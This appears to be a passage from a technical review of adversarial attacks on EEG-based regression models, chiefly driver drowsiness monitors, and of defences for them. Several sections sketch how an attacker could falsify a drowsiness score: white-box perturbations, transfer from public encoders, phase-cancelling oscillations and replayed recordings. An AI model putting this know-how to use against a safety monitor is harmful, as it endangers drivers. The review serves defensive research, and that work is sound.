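Because of the hinge, the attack's objective does not improve once the output passes the target. Chernikova and colleagues adapted the same attack by rewarding a larger squared error, which keeps growing as the prediction gets worse. Deng and colleagues' attack, Opt, is closer to CW-R, but it also penalises an output beyond the target.

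For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the constant c determines whether the attacker changes the input at all. Moving the input a small distance s along w reduces the hinge term by c‖w‖₂s but increases the size term by s. If c‖w‖₂ is below 1, the attacker gains nothing by moving the input. If it is above 1, the attacker moves the input until the prediction reaches the target, which gives the smallest perturbation worked out earlier for a linear model.

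In the earlier example with 1,000 weights of 0.01, ‖w‖₂ is 0.316, so c must exceed about 3.2. For a neural network, the right value of c varies by input, so CW-R tries nine values for each input and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

The search is meant to lower c after a success and raise it after a failure, but the printed pseudocode changes c before recording whether the previous value worked. After a failure at the starting value of 0.01, the search would try only values of 5,000 or more. This is presumably a mistake, and it may not matter much, since in the linear case every sufficiently large c gives the same solution.

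CW-R also has to keep the input within its permitted range, which Meng and colleagues take to be 0 to 1. They write each value as ½(tanh ω + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimise ω without constraints.

### Taking sign-gradient steps instead

IFGSM-R, their second attack, uses the same hinge penalty ℓ but takes steps of a fixed size:

x′ₘ₊₁ = Clip{x′ₘ − α · sign(∇ℓ)}

As in PGD, clipping keeps every value within ε of its original. Until the output has risen by t, the gradient of ℓ is −∇f, so each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the output. After that, the gradient is zero and the input stops changing.

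This also avoids the zero gradient that squared error can have at the start. The target is t above the clean output, so the penalty has a nonzero gradient from the first step unless the model is flat at that point.

Meng and colleagues ran IFGSM-R with up to 25 steps of 0.001 and tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.03. IFGSM-R is much faster than CW-R but perturbs the input more, because it changes every value by the same amount regardless of how much that value affects the output. Its last step can also overshoot the target.

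### Nearly every attack reached the target

Both attacks had a target of t = 0.2, which was also the success threshold. In every test, about 99% to 100% of the altered trials met it. The table gives the results for the neural network in the within-subject driving test. RMSE (root mean squared error) is the typical distance between the prediction and the true score.

| Change to the EEG | RMSE | Mean output | Attack success rate | L2 size of the change |
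|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1355 | 0.3715 | – | – |
| CW-R | 0.2368 | 0.5717 | 99.94% | 0.5858 |
| IFGSM-R | 0.2788 | 0.6168 | 99.54% | 1.7338 |
| Random noise | 0.1355 | 0.3715 | 0.00% | 1.8663 |

CW-R raised the average output by almost exactly 0.2. IFGSM-R overshot, raising it by 0.245, and used a perturbation about three times as large. If each trial had 225,000 voltages, as in the earlier example, CW-R changed a typical value by about 0.0012 on the assumed scale of 0 to 1.

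The higher RMSE comes mostly from the shift that the attack forces. If a model's errors average zero and an attack adds 0.2 to every prediction, the RMSE rises from 0.1355 to √(0.1355² + 0.2²), or 0.242. CW-R's RMSE of 0.2368 is close to that, so it adds little information about the attack beyond the success rate.

The size of the perturbation varied far more than the success rate did. The next table shows the average L2 size for CW-R.

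| Data and model | Within-subject | Cross-subject |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, neural network | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Vigilance task, neural network | 3.70 | 0.53 |
| Vigilance task, ridge regression | 6.75 | 0.47 |

In the vigilance task, attacks on the within-subject models needed perturbations 7 to 14 times as large as attacks on the cross-subject models did. Meng and colleagues don't discuss this difference. One possible explanation is that the within-subject models made little use of the EEG. A model that nearly always predicts a person's usual reaction time can be fairly accurate for that person, and its output is hard to shift by perturbing the EEG.

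If a model gives the same output for every input, no attack can change its prediction. This can happen in practice, and *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) checks for it in a model of driver vigilance. A low attack success rate or a large required perturbation is therefore a good sign only if the model also predicts well.

### Why random noise did nothing

When Meng and colleagues added random noise about as large as the larger of the two attack perturbations, the RMSE and the mean output stayed the same to four decimal places. How the models process EEG helps explain this.

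The perturbations alter the EEG signal, while the models use band powers computed from it. Suppose one electrode records a theta oscillation with an amplitude of 10 microvolts. An attacker who adds a 0.1-microvolt oscillation in phase with it raises the amplitude to 10.1 microvolts and the power by 2%. Adding the same oscillation in opposite phase lowers the power by 2%. An oscillation with a random phase is as likely to lower the power as to raise it, and on average raises it by 0.01%.

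Most of the random noise also falls outside the frequencies that the models use. At 250 readings per second, its power spreads evenly over frequencies up to 125 Hz, so only about 7% lies between 4 and 13 Hz. Noise limited to that range would have been a fairer comparison, although it would still lack the right phase.

Meng and colleagues computed average spectrograms for the neural network on the vigilance data, using one electrode at the top of the head. A spectrogram shows how strong a signal is at each frequency over time. The perturbations had most of their energy between 3 and 10 Hz, spread almost evenly over the trial. They were so weak that the average spectrograms of clean and attacked trials looked alike. In plots of individual trials, the clean and attacked signals almost completely overlapped.

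Meng and colleagues conclude that a person could not tell the perturbed trials from the originals and that a computer program would find it very difficult. The plots support the claim about people, but the researchers didn't test any program. An average over many trials can hide changes in individual ones, and a program could check only the frequencies where the perturbations are concentrated.

### Transfer between ridge regression and the neural network

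Perturbations computed on the neural network also raised the output of ridge regression, and vice versa. The effect was weaker than on the model they were computed on, but still large. Meng and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks are possible.

Deng and colleagues found very poor transfer between steering networks, but their result isn't directly comparable with Meng and colleagues' result for EEG models. They counted only shifts above a threshold, while Meng and colleagues report how far the average output moved, a measure that includes partial successes. The EEG models also have more in common because both receive the same theta and alpha powers, so a perturbation that raises the power at an important electrode is likely to affect both, whereas the steering networks had to learn their own features from the images.

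The test also favoured the attacker. It covered only within-subject models on the vigilance data, so the substitute was a model of the same person's EEG. A real attacker might have recordings only from other people, or might not know which features the target uses.

### How large is a shift of 0.2?

A driver with a score of 0.37 responds in about 1.8 seconds, and one with a score of 0.57 in about 2.3 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in that extra half-second. In the vigilance task, the average prediction is about 0.53, which suggests that the output is in seconds. If so, the attack added at least a fifth of a second to a typical predicted reaction time.

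These shifts are large for a person, but an attack that moves the prediction by 0.2 adds about as much error as the models already make on a new user. In the cross-subject tests, the RMSE without any attack was 0.21 to 0.22 for driving and 0.23 to 0.24 for the vigilance task. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues reached a similar RMSE of 0.235 on the driving data with a method that needs only five samples from the new driver.

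Newer models haven't clearly solved this problem. Researchers often test them on SEED-VIG, a dataset from a different driving simulator in which the target is the proportion of time the driver's eyes are closed. *CBraMod* (2024) lists several networks with an RMSE of about 0.28 on this target, which also runs from 0 to 1. Their reported R² scores imply that always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 0.32. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) tested large pretrained EEG models on new people without retraining them, and most did no better than predicting the average.

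The attack can still do harm even though the models already make errors. An attacker chooses the direction of the shift and can maintain it for a whole journey, while at least part of the ordinary error changes direction from moment to moment. A monitor that averages its scores over several minutes would reduce those random errors but not a constant shift. Large ordinary errors could also make an attack harder to notice.

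The within-subject errors are lower, at 0.13 to 0.18, but they may understate the error to expect in driving. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues computed a score every three seconds from the preceding 30 seconds of EEG, so neighbouring samples shared 90% of their data. If Meng and colleagues did the same, their random split put near-copies of the test samples into the training set. Testing on a separate drive would give a more realistic estimate.

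### Success measured against the model's own prediction

Meng and colleagues first define the attack as raising the output to at least y + t, where y is the true value. Both attacks and the success rate, however, use the clean prediction f(x) instead of y. This makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know the true value, but it means a successful attack can make a prediction more accurate.

Suppose a driver's true score is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.35. An attack that raises the prediction to 0.55 counts as a success, even though it reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.05. With cross-subject errors above 0.2, this could happen fairly often. But the RMSE rose in every test, so the attacks made the predictions worse overall.

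### Hiding drowsiness means lowering the score

All the reported attacks raise the output. This would give a driver unnecessary warnings, which are a nuisance and might lead the driver to switch the monitor off. The danger that Meng and colleagues describe, however, requires a low score for a drowsy driver. They note that attacks can also lower the output, and they treat the two directions as equivalent.

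This is reasonable for small perturbations. An attacker with white-box access can reverse the sign of the perturbation, which turns a 2% rise in theta power into a 2% fall. A neural network may respond differently in the two directions, but the method itself favours neither.

If high theta power raises the drowsiness score, an attacker with less knowledge could cause false warnings more easily than hide real drowsiness. Adding a strong 6 Hz oscillation raises theta power almost regardless of its phase. Lowering theta power requires cancelling an existing oscillation, so the attacker has to know that oscillation's phase.

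A shift of 0.2 might also be too small to hide a very drowsy driver. Suppose the monitor warns at a score of 0.5. A driver who takes 2.4 seconds to respond has a score of 0.6, and an attack that lowers it to 0.4 prevents the warning. A driver who takes 3.9 seconds has a score of 0.9, so the attacker would need a shift of more than 0.4. Meng and colleagues report results only for 0.2, averaged over all trials. The share of warnings that an attack suppresses among drivers who are actually drowsy would be a more informative measure.

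They also tested no defence and left that for future work.

### Later attacks on EEG

Meng and colleagues' study appears to describe the only published attack on an EEG regression model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a systematic review, credits them with the first such attack and notes that researchers have studied regression much less than classification. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of neurotechnology security, still defines adversarial perturbations as changes that make a model misclassify its input, which would exclude changes that falsify a drowsiness score. Its examples are attacks that make a speller output any character the attacker chooses.

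The closest later work on drowsiness uses heartbeats instead of EEG. *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) attacks six classifiers that detect drowsiness from variations in the time between heartbeats. Only one kept an F1 score above 60% under attack. Adversarial training helped considerably, and the best retrained model kept an F1 score of 79%. These models only decide whether a driver is drowsy, so the results don't show how far an attack could shift a continuous drowsiness estimate.

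Recent attacks on EEG models target other classification tasks. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) examines systems that recognise people by their brain signals, and *RobustSeiz* (2026) tests seizure detectors. A seizure detector raised about 250 false alarms in 24 hours under one version of the single-step attack FGSM.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) may matter most for future regression models. It considers an attacker who has a publicly released EEG encoder (a network that turns EEG into general-purpose features) and a few labelled examples, but cannot see or query the private model built on that encoder. Perturbations computed from the encoder and examples still transferred to private models in three EEG tasks. Researchers also build vigilance regression models on pretrained encoders, so these models could share the weakness. Testing this would require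 an attack objective for a continuous output, and the hinge penalty in CW-R would be an obvious choice.

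## Defences for EEG decoders and how feasible the attacks are

Researchers developing defences for EEG decoders have concentrated on classifiers. Many tests use motor imagery, in which a person imagines moving a hand, the feet or the tongue and the decoder identifies which. Others use the brain responses that let a speller identify a letter. Meng and colleagues did not test any defences on their regression models, so the evidence about defences for models with numerical outputs is indirect.

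Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) knew of no defence designed for EEG, so in *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* they compared five general adversarial training methods on three datasets. More specialised methods have appeared since. Parts of them would work for any type of output, but others could remove the changes that a drowsiness monitor has to measure.

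### Aligning each person's EEG before adversarial training

EEG differs so much between people that a network trained on one group often does badly on someone new. Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), which Chen, Wang and Wu published in 2024, reduces these differences before training on attacked trials. Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explains a widely used alignment method. Combined with adversarial training, it works as follows:

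1. Filter each person's EEG and cut it into N trials. Trial Xₙ is a matrix with one row per electrode and one column per moment.
2. For each person, calculate the average covariance matrix R = (1/N) Σ XₙXₙᵀ.
3. Replace every trial Xₙ with R^(−1/2)Xₙ. Averaged over a person's trials, all electrodes then have the same power and are uncorrelated with each other.
4. Pool everyone's aligned trials. For each trial, look for the perturbation within the budget that raises the network's loss the most, and train the network on the attacked trials.
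5. Recompute the perturbations as the network changes.

Steps 4 and 5 approximately solve

min over θ of the average of max L(θ, X + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's parameters. Deng and colleagues instead retrained their steering networks on a fixed set of attacked images, which is a weaker defence.

*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) describes ABAT as improving accuracy on both clean and attacked trials, but its experiments are less favourable to combining alignment with adversarial training. All 15 training methods it compares used aligned data, so its ordinary adversarial training closely resembles ABAT. The table shows accuracy on clean trials from people who were not in the training data, averaged over the classes.

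| Dataset | Classes | Alignment only | Alignment and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery 1 | 6 | 38.9% | 29.3% |
| Motor imagery 2 | 4 | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Motor imagery 3 | 2 | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| Brain responses 1 | 2 | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Brain responses 2 | 2 | 70.8% | 69.6% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, by almost ten points on the hardest one. White-box attacks then lowered the trained networks' accuracy only slightly further. The same research group also built a benchmark around alignment, and *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025) uses it to compare defences.

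Alignment and adversarial training could both be used with a regression model, since alignment needs no labels and adversarial training works with any loss, including squared error. But alignment could hide drowsiness. Suppose we align a single electrode, where a driver's theta power is 1 when alert and 4 when drowsy. If R comes from a recording of the alert driver, the aligned values are still 1 and 4. If R comes from the last ten minutes and the driver was drowsy throughout, the aligned value is 1, and the driver looks alert. This problem hardly arises in motor imagery, where each person's trials cover all the movements about equally. A drowsiness monitor could avoid the problem by computing R only once, while the driver is known to be alert.

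### Training without pooling the recordings

SAFE uses federated training, which keeps each person's recordings private. Each device trains its own copy of the network on one person's EEG and sends only the parameters to a server, which averages them. Jia and colleagues add three measures:

- The network rescales its internal features using the average and spread of the current batch of trials, instead of values stored during training.
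- Each device trains on trials attacked with single-step FGSM, which needs little computing power.
- Before each update, training also shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This favours networks whose performance doesn't depend on exact weights.

The next table shows how much the measures contribute. White-box perturbations changed each reading by up to 5% of the signal's standard deviation, and black-box perturbations by up to 10%.

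| Measures | Motor imagery 1: clean | White-box | Black-box | Brain responses 1: clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 10.3% | 26.2% | 77.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Batch rescaling | 42.3% | 12.9% | 40.9% | 81.2% | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial training | 26.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 79.2% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| All three | 41.9% | 27.8% | 41.3% | 81.6% | 75.1% | 80.4% |

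On clean trials, SAFE had the best average accuracy of all 15 methods on every dataset. Under white-box attack, its accuracy on the six-class task was 27.8%, which is better than the 16.7% expected from guessing but far too low for a useful device.

Nearly all of the protection against black-box attacks comes from batch rescaling, possibly because the output for a trial depends on the other seven trials in its batch, which could make an attacker's test queries less informative. If so, an attacker who accounts for the batch might do better.

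Adversarial training and the weight shifts would carry over to regression because they need only a loss function, but batch rescaling probably wouldn't. If a monitor produces a score every three seconds from the preceding 30 seconds of EEG, eight consecutive inputs cover 51 seconds. The driver's state hardly changes in that time, so subtracting the batch average would remove most of the information about how drowsy the driver is.

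### Accuracy that rises under attack

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports much better results for a small convolutional network that classifies spectrogram images of EEG. Its accuracy was 88.2% on clean images and 73.0% after an FGSM attack. The paper also reports accuracies of 100% with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 99.94% with a budget of 0.5, apparently for networks retrained on attacked images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to half the full range.

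An attack should not make a classifier more accurate, but another network in the same comparison went from 47.7% accuracy on clean images to 99.4% under attack. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that their results may look unusually strong, and attribute them partly to the spectrograms and to averaging several networks. A more likely explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a retrained network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, a clue that a real attacker would not supply.

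The same mistake is possible in regression. FGSM on squared error pushes each prediction further in the direction of its error, so the perturbation reveals whether the prediction was too high or too low. A network trained on such inputs could learn to use this information to correct its errors, but the correction would work only under this attack. A better test would also use attacks that push the output in a chosen direction regardless of the true value.

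A decoder can also check each trial for signs of an attack and process only the trials that look normal, as in the two-stage system of *Adversarial resilience in EEG-based BCI systems* (2025). The check would work the same way in front of a regression model. However, a speller can ask the user to repeat a rejected letter, while a drowsiness monitor that rejects several minutes of EEG leaves the driver without a warning, which may be all the attacker wants.

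### Smaller networks for portable devices

Portable BCIs often need compressed networks. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Either could conceivably disrupt an attack by changing the network's gradients. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested this on EEG from nine people performing motor imagery, in which they imagined one of four movements. The table shows the results for EEGNet, a small convolutional network, when PGD could change each standardised reading by at most 0.005.

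| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of the weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| 8-bit, quantised after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8-bit, retrained after quantisation | 57.5% | 22.5% |

Compression gave no protection. The network with 70% of its weights pruned lost only two points under attack, but it was little better than guessing before the attack. A regression model that always predicts the average would also look misleadingly robust.

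If the EEG has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, a budget of 0.005 allows a change of only 0.05 microvolts per reading. Rehman and Shafique also ran the 8-bit networks on a small computer for portable devices. The networks' predictions on this computer matched those from the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases, so the weakness isn't an artefact of the simulation.

They measured transferability by dividing the loss of accuracy from a transferred attack by the loss from a direct one. Perturbations computed on the original EEGNet were 96.3% as effective as direct attacks on the half-pruned version, and 99.4% as effective on the 8-bit version. Pruning therefore slightly reduced transferability, but the transferred attack still lowered the half-pruned network's accuracy to about 25%, which is chance level.

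These findings would probably carry over to regression because PGD depends on gradients, which compression left largely unchanged. For regression, an analyst would measure transfer by the ratio of the output shifts. The size of the shift would also matter, because numerical error has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's accuracy can't fall below zero. The experiments cover only one dataset, two kinds of network and digital attacks.

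### Attacks computed on public encoders

The attack in *SW-ProxyCE* reaches a private model through the public encoder it was built on. It works in three steps:

1. Run 20 examples of each class through the encoder and average their features to get a typical point for each class.
2. Rescale the features so that directions in which trials of the same class vary widely don't dominate the comparison.
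3. Take one gradient step that moves the attacked trial's features away from the point for its own class and towards the others. Each reading can change by up to 0.1 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the attack on motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection. With three general-purpose encoders, it lowered accuracy by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an attack that ignores the classes. The average drop was 31.8 points when the private model's owner had only added a linear layer to the unchanged encoder, and 14.0 points when the owner had retrained the whole network. Retraining therefore gives some protection, but not reliably. MIRepNet, an encoder designed for motor imagery, lost at least 44 points whether or not it was retrained.

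Examples from a different dataset, recorded from one person with different equipment, still lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average. This makes the attack more plausible, since the attacker doesn't need recordings from the target's users. But the perturbation budget was 20 times the one in the table for EEGNet, and the attacker also needs the complete trial and its correct label.

Drowsiness scores have no classes to average, so an attacker would need a different objective. The attacker could fit a small regression model to the encoder's features and look for a perturbation that lowers the model's output. The attacker would then not need the correct answer for each trial, because the goal is only a lower score. But the substitute might transfer poorly. In one motor imagery test with one encoder, a substitute classifier trained on the same examples lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, compared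 with 23.7 points for the method based on class averages.

### Getting the perturbation into the signal

Most of these attacks alter data that are already digital. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* describes an early version as a jamming module between the signal processing and the machine learning model. Malware on the computer that runs the decoder could alter the data at that point. An attacker who controls only the link from the amplifier would need a perturbation that still works after the decoder filters and rescales the signal.

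Adding the perturbation at the scalp is harder still. A voltage applied at one point spreads to the neighbouring electrodes, so the attacker can't choose a separate signal for each. Suppose a linear model gives 22 electrodes weights of the same size but random signs. An attacker who controls each electrode separately can make all 22 contributions add up. If the same voltage reaches every electrode, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is only √22, or about 4.7, times a single contribution, roughly a fifth of the effect. *SW-ProxyCE* counts a 2022 study of physically constrained attacks by Wang and colleagues among the more practically motivated work on EEG.

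Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022), in *Adversarial Stimuli*, changed what people saw while they used a motor imagery decoder, without altering the EEG signal directly. In preliminary experiments, minor visual changes significantly reduced the decoder's performance for all participants, and the effect was stronger under induced stress. This shows that an attacker can disrupt a decoder through what its user sees, but not that they can make it produce a chosen output. With a drowsiness monitor, a distracting image might also make the driver more alert, in which case a lower drowsiness score would be correct.

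### Acting before the trial is complete

A gradient attack normally computes the perturbation from the whole trial. In live use, the decoder has already received the earlier readings by the time the trial ends, so the attacker can no longer change them.

The attack on spellers in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) avoids this problem with perturbations prepared in advance, one for each letter the attacker might want the speller to output. This kind of speller flashes letters and detects the brain's response to the one the user wants. The response follows the flash after a fairly regular delay, so a fixed perturbation timed to the flash lines up with it. In one example, the attack made the speller read Y as N, although the signals before and after the attack almost completely overlapped.

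Drowsiness monitoring has no flash to set the timing, so a fixed oscillation can't reliably cancel the driver's theta waves. Such an oscillation is better suited to causing false warnings, but even that requires a fairly strong signal. If the brain oscillation is 10 microvolts, raising average power by 20% requires an added oscillation of about 4.5 microvolts, which is much easier to notice than the perturbations in the white-box attacks.

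To lower the power, the attacker could follow the oscillation as it happens and add a small signal in opposite phase. At 6 Hz, one cycle lasts 167 milliseconds. A delay of 20 milliseconds would leave about 73% of the effect, a delay of 42 would leave none, and a delay of 83 would raise the power. This attack doesn't need the complete trial, but it needs a fast connection and a good prediction of the brain's next oscillation.

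Altering only part of the signal may not make an attack much easier. Chowdhury and Hossain cite an attack on EEG classifiers, SAGA, that cut accuracy by 77% on average while changing only 5% of the data. But if a drowsiness model averages power over 30 seconds, an attacker limited to 5% of that window, or 1.5 seconds, would have to raise the power in those seconds fivefold to increase the average by 20%.

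### Simpler ways to falsify the result

The strongest reasons for concern are that white-box attacks need only tiny changes and that public encoders can expose private models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* concludes that attacks on EEG-based BCIs have become increasingly practical. Attacks are also easy to deliver when the attacker supplies the signal. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, the attacker alters stolen EEG recordings until an authentication system accepts them, without knowing how the system works. In tests on six datasets, some ways of turning EEG into a signature were much more vulnerable than others.

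For a drowsiness monitor, however, anyone who can alter the EEG probably has easier options. They could replay a recording of the same driver when alert. Replay worked best in the water plants when the attacker controlled all the readings, and an attacker who controls an EEG amplifier has that control over every electrode. Malware on the decoder's computer could report a low score, and a driver who wants to avoid warnings could take the headset off.

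*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* describes other attacks that need no adversarial perturbation. An attacker could install malicious firmware through an update, swap the device for a counterfeit, or lock its data with ransomware. Someone within about a metre could disrupt its electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, using basic tools costing less than a few hundred dollars. As evidence that supply-chain tampering is a real threat, the review cites incidents involving network equipment and access cards, not BCIs. The attacks in *AERIAL*, *SW-ProxyCE* and *SAFE* were all computer experiments on recorded EEG.

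If the device stores the EEG it received, an adversarial perturbation would be harder to detect in an accident investigation than a false score. Running the decoder again on the stored EEG would expose a score that malware had replaced, but perturbed EEG would produce the same wrong score again and look normal. A replayed recording would pass this check too, although an investigator could recognise it by comparing it with earlier sessions.

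If the amplifier signed its data cryptographically, the decoder could reject anything altered in transit. The signed data would also need a timestamp or counter so that the decoder could recognise replayed recordings, which still carry valid signatures. This would protect classifiers and regression models equally well, but it would not stop attacks that compromise the amplifier itself or change what the user sees.

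## General defences: training for stability and certified bounds

Most of the defences described so far, such as alarm thresholds in a plant or image filters in a car, suit one application. A defender can also train the regression model itself so that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. After training, the defender can average the model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. The defender can then calculate a certificate, a proven bound on how far any perturbation within a stated budget can move this average.

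### Penalising only excessive changes

A simple stability penalty compares the output at a training point x with the output at a randomly perturbed point x + Δ. Training then minimises the average of

(y − f(x))² + λ · E[(f(x) − f(x + Δ))²]

where E is the average over the random perturbations and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a linear model, if each input changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the penalty equals ε²‖w‖₂²/3. It then works like the penalty in ridge regression.

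Nguyen and Raff want to leave legitimate changes unpenalised, so they estimate the permissible change from the training data:

1. For each training point xᵢ, find the nearest other training point xⱼ.
2. Draw random perturbations no longer than β‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where β is a constant. This keeps the perturbations small where the data are dense.
3. Penalise a change in the output only if it exceeds the difference between the two labels, |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

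Writing d for f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + Δ), the regularizer is

Ω = E[d² · 1(|d| > |yᵢ − yⱼ|)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and Raff estimate the average from 100 random perturbations.

Suppose a house sold for $200,000 and the most similar house in the data sold for $206,000. For inputs close to the first house's, the predicted price can change by up to $6,000 without a penalty. A change of $7,000 is penalised in full, not just for the extra $1,000.

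The method relies heavily on a single neighbour. If both houses happened to sell for the same price, the method would penalise any change, and if one price was a fluke, it would permit changes that are far too large. Random perturbations also rarely point in the direction an attacker would choose, and Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that these perturbations may miss the regions where attacks succeed.

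### What a Lipschitz bound guarantees

A function f is K-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x + δ)| ≤ K‖δ‖ for every x and δ. An attacker with a perturbation budget of ε can then shift the output by at most Kε. For a linear model under an L∞ budget, the smallest valid K is ‖w‖₁, so the maximum shift is ε‖w‖₁, as calculated earlier.

A single K has to cover the steepest part of the function, so it gives a loose bound on the flatter parts. A local Lipschitz bound allows a different K at each point. Nguyen and Raff present their regularizer as a way to encourage such a bound, using neighbouring points to estimate the permissible slope. If the two houses are 0.5 apart on the normalised inputs, the slope between them is $12,000 per unit, so a perturbation of 0.1 should shift the price by at most $1,200. The regularizer is looser because it permits a change of $6,000 anywhere within its radius, even at a distance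 of 0.1. It also acts only around the training points and provides no guarantee for new inputs.

A defender could instead calculate a valid K for the finished network by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of five layers can stretch its input at most threefold, this gives K = 3⁵ = 243, although the network may never stretch any input that much. Zhang and Frank (2026) note in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* that Lipschitz methods typically require access to the model's parameters and scale poorly to deep networks.

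### Ship engines and house prices

Nguyen and Raff tested the regularizer on small networks for six prediction tasks. Two of these use data from a simulated naval vessel with a gas turbine, and the network estimates how far the compressor and the turbine have decayed. The table shows the mean squared error for five of the tasks. The figures after ± are standard deviations over six training runs.

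| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, PGD | Regularizer, clean | Regularizer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.0173 ± 0.0048 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 ± 0.0025 |
| Turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.0132 ± 0.0027 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 ± 0.0045 |
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 ± 2.0 | 14.8 | 25.0 ± 1.2 |
| CT image location | 94 | 522 ± 25 | 145 | 321 ± 42 |
| Murder counts | 1,840 | 2,010 ± 181 | 252 | 287 ± 4 |

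The regularizer cut the typical error under attack on house prices from about $7,000 to $5,000, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On the CT images, it reduced the error under attack but raised the clean error by half. Most of the improvement on murder counts came from a better fit, since the clean error fell almost as much as the error under attack.

The ship results are much weaker. The attack made the compressor error about 50 times as large without the defence and almost 40 times with it. For the turbine, the gain is far smaller than the variation between training runs, so there is no good evidence that the regularizer helped.

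One possible reason is that the radius of the random perturbations was too small. On the ship data, the most successful attacks hit points with close neighbours, where the regularizer tests only small perturbations. If these were smaller than the attacker's budget of 0.1, training never penalised the changes that the attacker exploited.

Nguyen and Raff also tested gradient regularization, which penalises the L1 norm of the loss gradient to approximate the worst perturbation instead of an average one. It did worse on house prices, with an error of 37.3 under PGD, but was the best single defence on a task that scores the risk of computer programs. They tuned all the defences against PGD with a known budget, so the defences may do worse against an attacker with a different budget.

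If a network fits a training label exactly, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so gradient regularization imposes no penalty there, even if the network's output changes sharply with its input.

### Why an exact fit can be fragile

Training labels usually contain random errors, and a model that fits the labels exactly reproduces those errors at the training points. The model can still be accurate on ordinary inputs if the errors are confined to narrow spikes around those points. New inputs rarely land on a spike, but an attacker can move an input onto one.

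Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that no method that fits noisy data exactly can avoid extra error under attack. If the attacker can move an input by up to r, the extra error depends on the largest label error among the training points within r of that input. With n training points and d input variables, the number of such points is roughly proportional to n·rᵈ.

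More data therefore makes an exact fit more vulnerable, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. If the label errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 0.8 when the attacker can reach one training point, 1.9 for ten and 2.7 for a hundred.

They compared two estimators on simulated data with one input, one that smooths over the label errors and one that fits every label exactly. For one of the test functions, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points reduced the smoothing estimator's squared error under attack from 0.19 to 0.12, but raised the exact-fitting estimator's error from 1.23 to 2.25.

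A neural network trained to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower behaved similarly. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack rose from 1.3 to 3.0, though the last figure is imprecise (standard error 1.2). The error under attack was lowest after 20 passes and the ordinary error after 30, so a defender may need to stop training slightly earlier than they would to minimise ordinary error alone.

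Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that for extremely wide networks, stopping training early at a suitable time makes the error under attack fall at the best possible rate as the data grow. If training continues until the network fits the training data exactly, the error under attack instead grows without limit as more training points come within the attacker's reach.

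This mechanism matters most for models with few inputs. If 300 cars were spread evenly over the range of two inputs, an attacker who could change each input by 0.1 of its range in either direction could typically reach 12 of them. With seven inputs, the expected number would be 0.004. Consistent with this, Peng and Yang found a smaller effect when the network used all seven inputs. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so a faint perturbation is very unlikely to turn one road image into another from the training set. Label errors at individual training points are therefore unlikely to explain why steering networks are so easy to attack.

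### Allowing for an uncertain attacker

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for the worst perturbation the defender can find. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead describe the attacker by a distribution p(x′ | x), the probability that the attacker changes a clean input x into x′. The defender can use it during training or at prediction time.

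The model learns to predict the label from many possible altered versions of each input, weighted by their probability. If the worst perturbation has all the probability and training produces a single set of parameters, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

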